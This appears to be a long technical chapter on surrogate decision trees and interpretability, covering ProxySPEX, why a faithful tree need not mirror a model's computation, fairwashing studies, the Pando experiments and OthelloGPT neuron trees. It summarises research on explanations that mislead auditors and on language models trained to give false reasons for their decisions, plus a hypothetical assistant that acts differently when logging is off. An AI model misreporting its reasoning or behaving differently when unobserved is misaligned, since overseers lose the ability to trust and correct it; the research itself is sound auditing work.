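An ensemble combines the predictions of many trees, so finding an interaction doesn't depend on a single tree happening to split first on the right factor. A random forest grows each tree on a resampled data set and considers a random selection of factors at each split. With the 12 factors above, about 83 trees in a forest of 500 would split first on the user's team or the files' owner. In those trees, the other factor would usually be the best next split whenever it was available. An analyst can count how often one factor appears directly below another and look for pairs that are much more common than the rest. With hundreds of factors, far fewer trees would split first on one of the two interacting factors, and the limits that Tan and colleagues proved apply.

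Gradient boosting grows small trees one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. It suits decisions that depend on a sum of separate effects, because each tree can model one of them. Comparing tree depths also gives a simple test for interactions. Boosted trees with one split each can only add up main effects, while trees of depth 2 can also represent interactions between two features. If the deeper version predicts new decisions clearly better, and both versions are well tuned, the AI model's output probably contains interactions on the scale on which boosting adds the trees together.

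An ensemble of trees can't be read as a single diagram. Five hundred trees with four leaves each have 2,000 leaves, and every prediction is a sum or average over all the trees, so no one path gives the reason for a decision. Fitting one CART tree to the ensemble's predictions would produce a diagram again, but it would also bring back the original problem, because if the ensemble has learned the team assistant's pattern correctly, neither factor has a main effect in its predictions either.

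### Interactions between parts of a prompt

An analyst can list the interactions in an ensemble's trees instead of drawing the trees. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this for a single prompt, where the factors are the prompt's words or sentences, each either present or hidden.

Their method builds on *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), which illustrates the problem with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately credit "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, although the positive meaning comes from the two together. SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients in the sum of products are large. It chooses which words to hide using an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages from noisy signals, to find the large coefficients without trying every combination. For a prompt with 100 parts, this takes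 about 20,000 queries.

ProxySPEX works as follows:

1. Divide the prompt into *n* parts and create versions that hide a random selection of them behind a placeholder. The experiments used between 2 and 8 times *n* log₂ *n* versions, or roughly 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 parts.
2. Send each version to the language model and record a number, such as its score for positive sentiment or how likely it finds its original answer.
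3. Fit gradient boosted trees that predict this number from which parts are present, with cross-validation to choose the settings.
4. Convert the trees into coefficients, one for each set of parts that appears together.
5. Keep the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough in the two tasks where Butler and colleagues checked this. If it improves the cross-validated error, re-estimate them by regression.

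Step 4 starts at the leaves. At each split, the program combines the left and right branches' coefficients for each set of factors. Half their sum becomes the coefficient for that set, and half their difference becomes the coefficient for that set plus the factor in the split. In a tree for the team assistant that splits first on the user's team, the files' owner has a coefficient of +0.4 in the left branch and −0.4 in the right. Half their sum is 0, so the owner has no main effect, and half their difference is 0.4, which is the coefficient for team and owner together. A tree that splits first on the owner gives the same coefficients, and so does one that starts with a split on urgency that doesn't change the predictions. The order of the splits can be unstable in a single tree, but it doesn't affect the coefficients, because they depend only on the tree's predictions.

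Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on movie reviews, two question-answering tasks and image captions, using models with at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They measured faithfulness as the R² between the predicted and actual outputs on 1,000 new random versions of each prompt. They compared ProxySPEX with LASSO, a regression that in this test had only main effects and set the weak ones to zero. ProxySPEX's faithfulness was about 15% to 25% higher on average. LASSO stopped improving as the number of queries rose, as you would expect without interaction terms.

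ProxySPEX also needed about a tenth as many queries as SPEX for equally faithful explanations. The difference in total time was smaller because fitting the trees takes time too. ProxySPEX took about a third as long as SPEX for the movie reviews and a fifth as long for the captions. SPEX was competitive with LASSO only at the largest query budgets in the experiment.

These savings depend on the interactions being hierarchical, meaning that large interactions come with large coefficients for smaller sets of the same parts. To check this, Butler and colleagues took the largest coefficients for 20 examples from each of two tasks. They removed one part at a time from each coefficient's set and found that, on average, the smaller set was also on the list more than 80% of the time.

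Main effects inflate that figure. A main effect has only one part, and removing it leaves the empty set, which is the overall average and is nearly always on the list. The paper's illustration scores 7/8 even though its only interaction is between parts 1 and 3, and part 3 has no main effect. A stricter measure, which requires every smaller set to be on the list, was also high but fell as the list grew longer.

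Boosted trees did poorly on simulated data with ten five-way interactions and no effects from smaller subsets of the same features. ProxySPEX relies on boosted trees, so it can miss the kind of interaction that a single greedy tree misses. SPEX doesn't need those smaller effects, so it is the better choice for such patterns if the analyst can run about ten times as many queries.

With either method, it's better to set the factor values in the deletion prompts directly than to hide sentences, and then use steps 3 to 5 on the resulting table. Hiding "Logging is on" produces a prompt that doesn't mention logging, which may affect the assistant differently from a prompt stating that logging is off.

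### When a missing interaction is evidence

If a tree doesn't show an interaction, that is evidence against the interaction only if the same procedure would probably have found one large enough to matter. You can check this by simulation, keeping the experiment's inputs but generating new decisions that contain an interaction of that size. Some of the simulations should use an XOR interaction. Running the whole procedure, including pruning, on many of these simulated datasets shows how often the interacting pair appears in the tree.

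Suppose the procedure finds a planted interaction 95% of the time and reports a false one 5% of the time. Finding nothing then divides the odds that the interaction exists by 19. If the procedure finds only 20% of planted interactions, with the same false-report rate, finding nothing divides the odds by about 1.2, which is almost no evidence. A CART tree with a minimum-gain rule would detect the XOR pattern even less often.

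With a dozen randomised factors, estimating every pair directly is usually simpler, using the difference of differences and the correction for multiple tests described earlier. With 10,000 decisions and an even mix, the margin of error after correcting for 66 pairs is at most about 7 percentage points. If every interval lies within 15 points of zero, the analyst can rule out pairwise interactions larger than that, averaged over the other factors, whatever the tree shows.

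The margin grows quickly with the number of factors, to about 15 points for three and 31 for four. An experiment of this size is therefore unlikely to detect an interaction among four factors unless the effect is very large.

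## What the tree does not show about the model's internal reasoning

All the checks so far concern a model's outputs. The strongest claim for surrogate trees is that a good enough tree also shows how the model computes those outputs. When Bastani and colleagues introduced their active-sampling algorithm, they wrote that a tree that approximates a black box well "mirrors the computation" inside it. (A black box is a model whose workings are hidden or too complicated to follow.)

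In their other 2017 paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani and colleagues claim only that the tree reflects the model's statistical properties. They use "reasoning process" to mean how the model's predictions respond when a feature changes, and a tree can provide evidence about that. The claim that the tree shows how the model computes its predictions is much stronger, and it fails even for a tree that matches every prediction.

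### Different computations with the same decisions

Suppose an assistant complies whenever the user is authorised or logging is off, and refuses otherwise. This tree describes its decisions perfectly:

```
Is the user authorised?
|-- yes: complies
|-- no:  Is logging on?
         |-- yes: refuses
         |-- no:  complies
```

So does this one:

```
Is logging on?
|-- no:  complies
|-- yes: Is the user authorised?
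         |-- yes: complies
         |-- no:  refuses
```

A weighted sum with a threshold gives the same decisions as the tree without checking the conditions in sequence. It adds one point if the user is authorised and one point if logging is off, and the decision is to comply if the total is at least 1.

| Request | Decision | Questions asked, authorisation first | Questions asked, logging first | Total in the weighted sum |
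|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised, unlogged | Complies | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Authorised, logged | Complies | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Unauthorised, unlogged | Complies | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Unauthorised, logged | Refuses | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The assistant could be using any of these procedures, or it could have memorised an answer for each of the four combinations. Whichever it does, both trees have 100% fidelity under any query distribution, and sending more requests of these four kinds would not reveal how it reaches its answers.

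The difference can matter when requests are less clear-cut. Suppose a user's permission may have expired and a notice says logging might be off. If each of these counts for half a point, an assistant that uses the weighted sum complies because the sum reaches 1. An assistant that checks whether the user is clearly authorised, and then whether logging is clearly off, would refuse. A tree fitted to clear-cut requests does not show that the two assistants would differ here.

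### The root can change when the model doesn't

The root of the tree isn't necessarily the factor that the model uses first, or the one that affects its decisions most. Bastani and colleagues encourage reading the root as the most important factor when they write that growing a tree greedily suits interpretation because more relevant features end up higher in the tree.

For example, suppose that 90% of requests to the assistant above come from authorised users and that half of each group's requests are logged. Authorised users always succeed and unauthorised users succeed half the time, so by the gain formula, splitting on authorisation gains 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.045. Unlogged requests always succeed and logged ones succeed 90% of the time, so splitting on logging gains 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. If 10% of requests come from authorised users instead, logged requests succeed 10% of the time and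 the gain from splitting on logging rises to 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.405.

| Requests from authorised users | Gain from authorisation | Gain from logging | Root of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.045 | 0.005 | Authorisation |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.125 | Tie |
| 10% | 0.045 | 0.405 | Logging |

The assistant follows the same rule in every row. An analyst with the first set of requests would report that it looks at authorisation first, while an analyst with the last set would report logging. Neither would have any evidence for this, because the root is only the factor that best separates the decisions in each set of requests.

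### Four claims and the evidence they need

Someone who says that a tree explains the deletion assistant could mean several things, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The tree predicts the assistant's decisions | Agreement on held-out requests from a stated query distribution |
| Logging affects the decisions | Prompts in which logging changes and nothing else changes systematically |
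| The assistant represents whether logging is on | A way to read this from its activations, and a change in its decisions when someone edits them |
| The assistant checks authorisation before logging | Edits at different stages of the computation, with results that only this order predicts |

Anyone who can send prompts to the model can test prediction and causal effect, but testing representation and order requires access to the network itself, including its activations, which are the numbers it computes between its input and its output.

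**Causal effect.** A tree fitted to request logs may split on maintenance even if the assistant responds only to logging, so a split isn't enough to show that a factor affects the decisions. Setting the factors at random solves this problem, as does changing one factor at a time in many different requests. Zhong and colleagues used the second method on language models they had trained to follow hidden trees. They gave each input field 10,000 new values while holding the other fields fixed, and counted the field as relevant if the output changed more than 1% of the time. This recovered the fields in the hidden trees.

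A factor can affect decisions even if the model has no general concept of it. The assistant might react to the word "off" in "Logging is off" and ignore "The audit trail is disabled", which means much the same. If many different wordings have the same effect, a general representation is more likely, but stronger evidence has to come from examining the network's internals.

Researchers often look for a representation of a factor by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the factor from the model's activations. A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the factor. If the prompt states that logging is on, the activations almost certainly contain that information, even if the model ignores it when deciding. The next step is to edit the activations until the probe's output changes, then check whether the model's decision changes too.

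A failed probe isn't conclusive either, because the model may represent the same information in different terms. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from a network trained on the board game Othello. The first researchers to study the network used linear probes to classify squares as black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong on more than 20% of them. Later researchers used linear probes to classify squares as holding the current player's disc, the opponent's disc or no disc, and these probes were over 99% accurate from the fourth layer onwards. The deletion assistant might likewise represent how risky a request is instead of whether the user is authorised.

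**Order.** The output can't reveal the order of the checks, but a late edit to the activations might. Take an authorised, unlogged request, which gives the assistant two sufficient reasons to comply. Let the computation run past the point where it would have checked the first factor, then erase one of the results:

| Late edit | If authorisation comes first | If logging comes first | If it uses a weighted sum |
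|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the authorisation result | No remaining reason to comply | Still complies | Still complies |
| Erase the logging result | Still complies | No remaining reason to comply | Still complies |

An assistant that really followed the authorisation-first tree would have skipped the logging question, so it would have no logging result to fall back on. The weighted sum would still have one point after either edit.

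In practice, it would be hard to find the right activations and edit them without disturbing anything else. We also have little reason to expect a language model to follow the tree's order. A standard transformer, the usual type of network for language models, runs all its layers on every prompt, so skipping one of the tree's questions would save no work. It can evaluate both factors in parallel and combine the results.

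### Faithful explanations that mislead people

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation can match a model perfectly and still mislead people by using a different feature. Their proof uses two features that are always equal in the data. The model uses the one that people would object to and the explanation uses the other, so their outputs always agree. Osbert Bastani was also first author of the earlier paper claiming that a good tree mirrors the model's computation.

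An explanation can hide objectionable features even when the remaining features are imperfect substitutes, though better substitutes make this easier. Lakkaraju and Bastani also give a limit on how much fidelity an explanation loses when it leaves out the objectionable features. Suppose the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model in 2% of cases, the best model without those features disagrees with the original in 3%, and explaining this replacement without them adds another 1% of error. Then some explanation without the objectionable features disagrees with the original model in at most 2 + 2 × 3 + 1 = 9% of cases.

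Lakkaraju and Bastani used a model for bail decisions to test the effect on people. Their data covered about 32,000 defendants in US state courts, with 37 features each. They first asked 47 law students which features such a model should and shouldn't use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous jail terms and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. The model was a short set of nested if-then rules, so the researchers could also show it directly to some of the students.

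In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, chosen at random. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Agreement with the model | Students who would trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
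| Explanation with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the two wanted features | 98.2% | 88% |

All three explanations matched the model almost equally well, so fidelity can't account for the difference in trust. The students mostly wrote about whether race and gender appeared in the explanations. They had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but it evidently did little to keep them from being misled. The groups had only about ten people each, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but a gap between roughly 10% and 70% or more is too large to dismiss.

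The other six students could explore several explanations, including some that showed how the model treated defendants of different races and genders. Only one of the six trusted the model. The sample is tiny, but it supports asking for the model's behaviour in each group that matters instead of accepting one overall summary.

A company could mislead an auditor about the deletion assistant in the same way. Suppose again that it complies if the user is authorised or logging is off, that 90% of requests come from authorised users, and that half are logged. The company shows the auditor a tree with one question, which predicts that authorised users succeed and all others fail. The tree agrees with 95% of the assistant's decisions, but it hides the fact that the assistant carries out every unlogged request from an unauthorised user. (Predicting "complies" every time would also be right in 95%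 of cases, so a baseline would have alerted the auditor.)

### Fairwashing

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, made the search for a flattering explanation automatic. They define fairwashing as promoting a false impression that a model respects ethical values. Their program, LaundryML, only needs the model's decisions. It produces rule lists, which are equivalent to trees in which every split has a leaf on one side, and gives each list the score

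(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

where lower is better. The error is the share of cases in which the list and the model disagree. Unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. A higher β makes the program care more about a fair appearance and less about fidelity. The program lists many good solutions, and a dishonest company can choose the most convenient one.

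Aïvodji and colleagues tested this on random forests trained on two standard data sets. One covers 32,561 people from the 1994 US census and is used to predict whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. The other covers 6,167 people with criminal records in Florida and is used to predict whether they will reoffend within two years. For each forest, they generated 50 rule lists at each of 12 settings, kept the lists that were at most half as unfair as the forest, and picked the most faithful of these.

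| Data set | Unfairness of the forest | Unfairness of the chosen list | Fidelity of the chosen list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

They also used an auditing tool to rank features by influence. Gender ranked second in the forest that predicted income, but last in the rule list that supposedly explained it. For predictions of reoffending, race fell from fifth in the original model to thirteenth in the rule list.

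The income result is more worrying than the reoffending result, because the reoffending list is wrong about a quarter of the model's decisions and shouldn't convince a careful auditor. Both fidelity figures also need a baseline, because a rule that gives everyone the same prediction is perfectly fair by this measure and can have fairly high fidelity if one prediction is much more common than the other.

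Even at 90.8% fidelity, a surrogate disagrees with the model in 9.2% of cases. If the two groups are of equal size, those disagreements could change the gap between them by up to 18.4 percentage points, which is more than the forest's gap of 13 points. An auditor who wants to know the gap should calculate it from the model's own decisions.

Explanations of single decisions are even easier to manipulate, because each has to fit only the cases most similar to one person's. Aïvodji and colleagues studied rejected women in the income data and found, for each one, a rule list that gave the same decision as the forest and had no measured unfairness among similar cases. A company could give each of these women an explanation that looks fair on its own, and none of them would see the overall pattern.

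*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations like the 2019 rule lists can also justify later unfair decisions, and that an explanation built for one model can work for another. It concludes that detection will be difficult in practice, although the 2019 rule lists were slightly less faithful on new cases than on the people whose complaints they were built to answer, which might have helped to detect them. The paper suggests measuring the risk by how much unfairness varies among all the high-fidelity explanations, which is similar to reporting a factor's importance over the whole Rashomon set instead of in one tree.

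### Rudin's objection and the case for predicting behaviour

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that trying to explain black box models when the stakes are high is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do catastrophic harm. She recommends building models that people can understand in the first place. If a bail model is itself a short tree, its splits are the real reasons for its decisions, so there is no separate explanation that could be unfaithful.

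*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes a similar case and doubts that high-stakes decisions ever need a black box. One of its examples is from the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with another company's proprietary model. The paper also criticizes most people who use machine learning for never trying to build an interpretable model.

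The objection is strong for problems such as bail, where the inputs are a table of a few dozen features and a simple model may do just as well. It is weaker for a language model that reads and writes ordinary text, because nobody has a short tree that can do the same work. But it can still apply to part of the system. The company with the deletion assistant could have ordinary software check the user's permission before any file is deleted, and leave only the conversation to the language model. That would be safer than relying on a surrogate tree to show how often the assistant makes the wrong decision.

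One reply to Rudin is that predicting a model's behaviour is useful even if you don't know how the model produces it. A company that learns that its assistant obeys 70% of unlogged requests from unauthorised users has good reason to withdraw it, whatever computation is responsible. The 2017 experiments by Bastani and colleagues include several defects that a tree could help to find:

- They trained a random forest to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, but deliberately included the time until it returned, which gives away the answer. All ten of the trees that they extracted used this invalid feature, and six had it at the root.
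- They extracted trees from ten forests that predicted students' grades. Gender appeared in seven of the trees, usually for students with low grades in another class. The gap between predictions for male and female students averaged 0.49 points out of 20 for these seven forests and 0.25 for the other three.
- Some neural networks that classified wines were much less accurate than others. The feature "chlorides" appeared in the top three layers of the trees for the poor networks, and never in those for the good ones.

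These findings don't depend on the model working like a tree, and each can be tested directly. The gender result needs such a test because Bastani and colleagues describe the gap as the effect of changing the gender label, but their formula compares predictions for male and female students, who may also differ in other ways. Changing only each student's gender entry and rerunning the forest would measure the effect of the label.

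I think an analyst can justifiably use the tree to predict the model's decisions on a stated kind of input, and to form hypotheses to test on the model. This doesn't justify using the tree to predict how the model will behave on very different inputs, where two computations that used to agree may give different results.

### Language models trained on known trees

Nobody knows the true rule behind most language models' decisions, so it's hard to check whether a method has found it. *Pando*, a 2026 study by Zhong and colleagues, avoids this problem by building in the rule. The researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with 2 billion parameters, to follow hidden decision trees, using 100,000 examples for each copy. The models decided whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violated a policy. Each tree had a depth of 1 to 4, and every path through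 it tested the same one to four fields, though not always in the same order.

One third of the models were trained to give the true reason for each decision, one third to give a false reason, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions. The false reasons came from a second tree that shared no fields with the real one. In the paper's example, the real rule depends on low oversight, logging being off and high estimated risk, but the model's explanation cites the user's lack of authorisation, a complex request and a low trust score.

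The test worked like this:

1. Choose 100 inputs and show the investigating system the model's decisions on ten of them, picked at random.
2. In some versions, add the output of one interpretability tool for the same ten inputs.
3. Have GPT-5.1 write down the rule that it thinks the model follows.
4. Have GPT-4.1 apply this rule to the other 90 inputs, and count how often it predicts the model's decision.

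*Tree voting* did not use the language models in steps 3 and 4. It generated 200,000 random trees, discarded every tree that disagreed with any of the ten decisions, and let the rest vote on each new input. It was built with the knowledge that the rule was a tree, a considerable advantage, but it used nothing from inside the model.

The tools that did best were based on gradients, which measure how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would shift if the text of a field changed slightly. A refined version called relevance patching (RelP) adjusts how the calculation passes back through the network. For models without training in explanation, the accuracies were:

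| Method | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 94.4% | 83.9% | 64.5% | 57.2% | 75.0% |
| Tree voting | 97.3% | 86.6% | 66.2% | 58.2% | 77.1% |
| Gradients | 96.6% | 87.7% | 68.5% | 58.6% | 77.9% |
| RelP | 96.6% | 90.4% | 70.9% | 60.8% | 79.7% |

Every method did well at depth 1 and poorly at depth 4, where guessing would be right about half the time. The poor results at depth 4 are unsurprising because a full tree of that depth has 16 leaves, and ten queries can reach at most ten of them. Tree voting did about as well as ordinary gradients, so knowing the right form of the rule helped about as much as this kind of access to the model's internals. Results with the other internal tools, including some popular in language model research, were within about two points of results with no tool.

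Internal access helped more with finding the relevant fields than with predicting decisions. At depth 4, Zhong and colleagues measured F1 scores for finding the fields of 56.7% with RelP, 45.0% with tree voting and 34.0% with the ten decisions alone. RelP therefore often found the right fields when there were too few examples to work out how they combined.

They also examined why most of the tools failed. In the car scenario, whether a field was part of the rule explained 56% of the variation in RelP's scores. It explained about 2% of the variation in scores from the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words. Which field was being scored explained 47%, whether or not the model used that field. The logit lens mostly picked up information that was present in the model, not information that determined the decision. So a successful probe for logging wouldn't show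 that the assistant uses logging to make its decisions.

The models' own explanations helped only when they were true. Zhong and colleagues obtained them by starting the model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting it continue. Adding truthful explanations to the ten decisions raised accuracy from 73.0% to 81.8%, better than any internal tool. Adding false ones lowered it from 75.0% to 73.1%. Tree voting, which doesn't use the explanations, reached 78.5% on the models that gave false ones. The result shows that a model can make reliable decisions but explain them unreliably. It doesn't show how often ordinary models do this, because the researchers trained these models to mislead.

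When Zhong and colleagues allowed more queries, all the methods improved and the gaps between them narrowed. RelP's lead over using the decisions alone fell from about ten points with three queries to about five with ten. An analyst who fits a surrogate tree usually has thousands of queries. If the goal is only to predict a model's decisions from a few known factors, more queries may therefore be a good substitute for examining its internals.

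Even these models aren't evidence that a tree mirrors the computation, and Zhong and colleagues don't claim that the models contain explicit trees. Their tests cover which fields affect the output and how well a method predicts it, but not the order in which a model uses the fields. A model could have learned a weighted sum, a set of separate rules or some mixture and still make nearly the same decisions as its tree. The experiment is also easier than a real audit, because the inputs have ten labelled fields and the true rule is always a small tree.

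### Trees fitted to neurons in an Othello network

A tree can describe what happens inside a network if the analyst fits it to the network's internal activity instead of its final output. The best example uses OthelloGPT, which has 25 million parameters and eight layers. In Othello, a move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. OthelloGPT learned to predict legal moves from lists of random legal games, without being given a board or the rules.

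There is good evidence that the network represents the board. Probes can read the state of each square from its activations. This is more informative than reading a fact stated in the prompt, because the input contains only a list of moves. When researchers edited the activations to change what the probes read, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board.

A 2024 research post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, proposed that the network works out the state of the board with many small rules, each covering a few squares. For example, when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the error.

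The post also looked at single neurons, the units that make up much of each layer. It reports 610 neurons that detected patterns that make a particular move legal, with an F1 score above 0.99 over 60,000 board positions. Switching off such neurons in layers 3 to 6 reduced the probability of the move by only 1.5% on average, though the effect on other squares was far smaller.

The 2024 work did not fit trees. Singh and colleagues did so in 2025, using this procedure:

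1. Record each neuron's activation during 6,000 games.
2. Describe each position with 320 yes/no factors: whether each square is empty, the player's or the opponent's, which square the last move used, and which discs it flipped.
3. Fit a regression tree of depth 4 that predicts the activation, with at least 50 cases in every leaf.
4. Collect the paths that lead to high activation and combine them into one rule, such as "C0 is empty and D1 is the opponent's and E2 is the player's, or…".

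In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons, or 45%. They fitted better than a sparse linear regression and an older rule-learning program. But a good fit shows only fidelity, meaning here that a tree's predictions match a neuron's activations. Singh and colleagues therefore intervened in the network to test whether the trees had captured what the neurons do.

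They first replaced whole groups of well-described neurons with the outputs of their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the same neurons, or fixed each at its average activation, performance fell sharply. The trees had therefore preserved most of what the rest of the network used from these neurons.

The more specific test used two patterns for each square, either of which would make a move there legal. Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons whose trees responded to one pattern, then compared positions with that pattern and positions with only the other one. If the trees are right, the move should become much less likely in the first group and change little in the second. The results for the 48 squares outside the centre were:

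| Effect of switching the neurons off | Move legal through the chosen pattern | Move legal through the other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability | 6.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |

The neurons clearly matter more for the pattern that their trees describe, though the ratio depends on the measure and is about two, four and ten in the three rows. Even for that pattern, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability in about two thirds of cases. Singh and colleagues accept that the network must also recognise legal moves in ways that their trees miss.

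This is much better evidence about a model's internal activity than a tree fitted only to its outputs, but it doesn't show that the network applies the tree's splits in order. A neuron of this type adds up weighted inputs and passes the total through a fixed function, so it works more like the weighted sum in the deletion example than like either tree. Singh and colleagues' rules also don't record the order of the splits, because "A and B" means the same as "B and A".

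Researchers also disagree about whether single neurons are the right units to describe. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, tested and rejected a theory of how the network computes which discs to flip. Its author suggests the results may be mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out readable rules. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the network may spread some computations over many neurons, and that trees of depth 4 can't express a rule with five conditions. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a UCLA thesis, studies a network for a smaller, 6 × 6 board. It trains a second model to break the activations down into separate features, then fits decision trees to those features instead of to the neurons.
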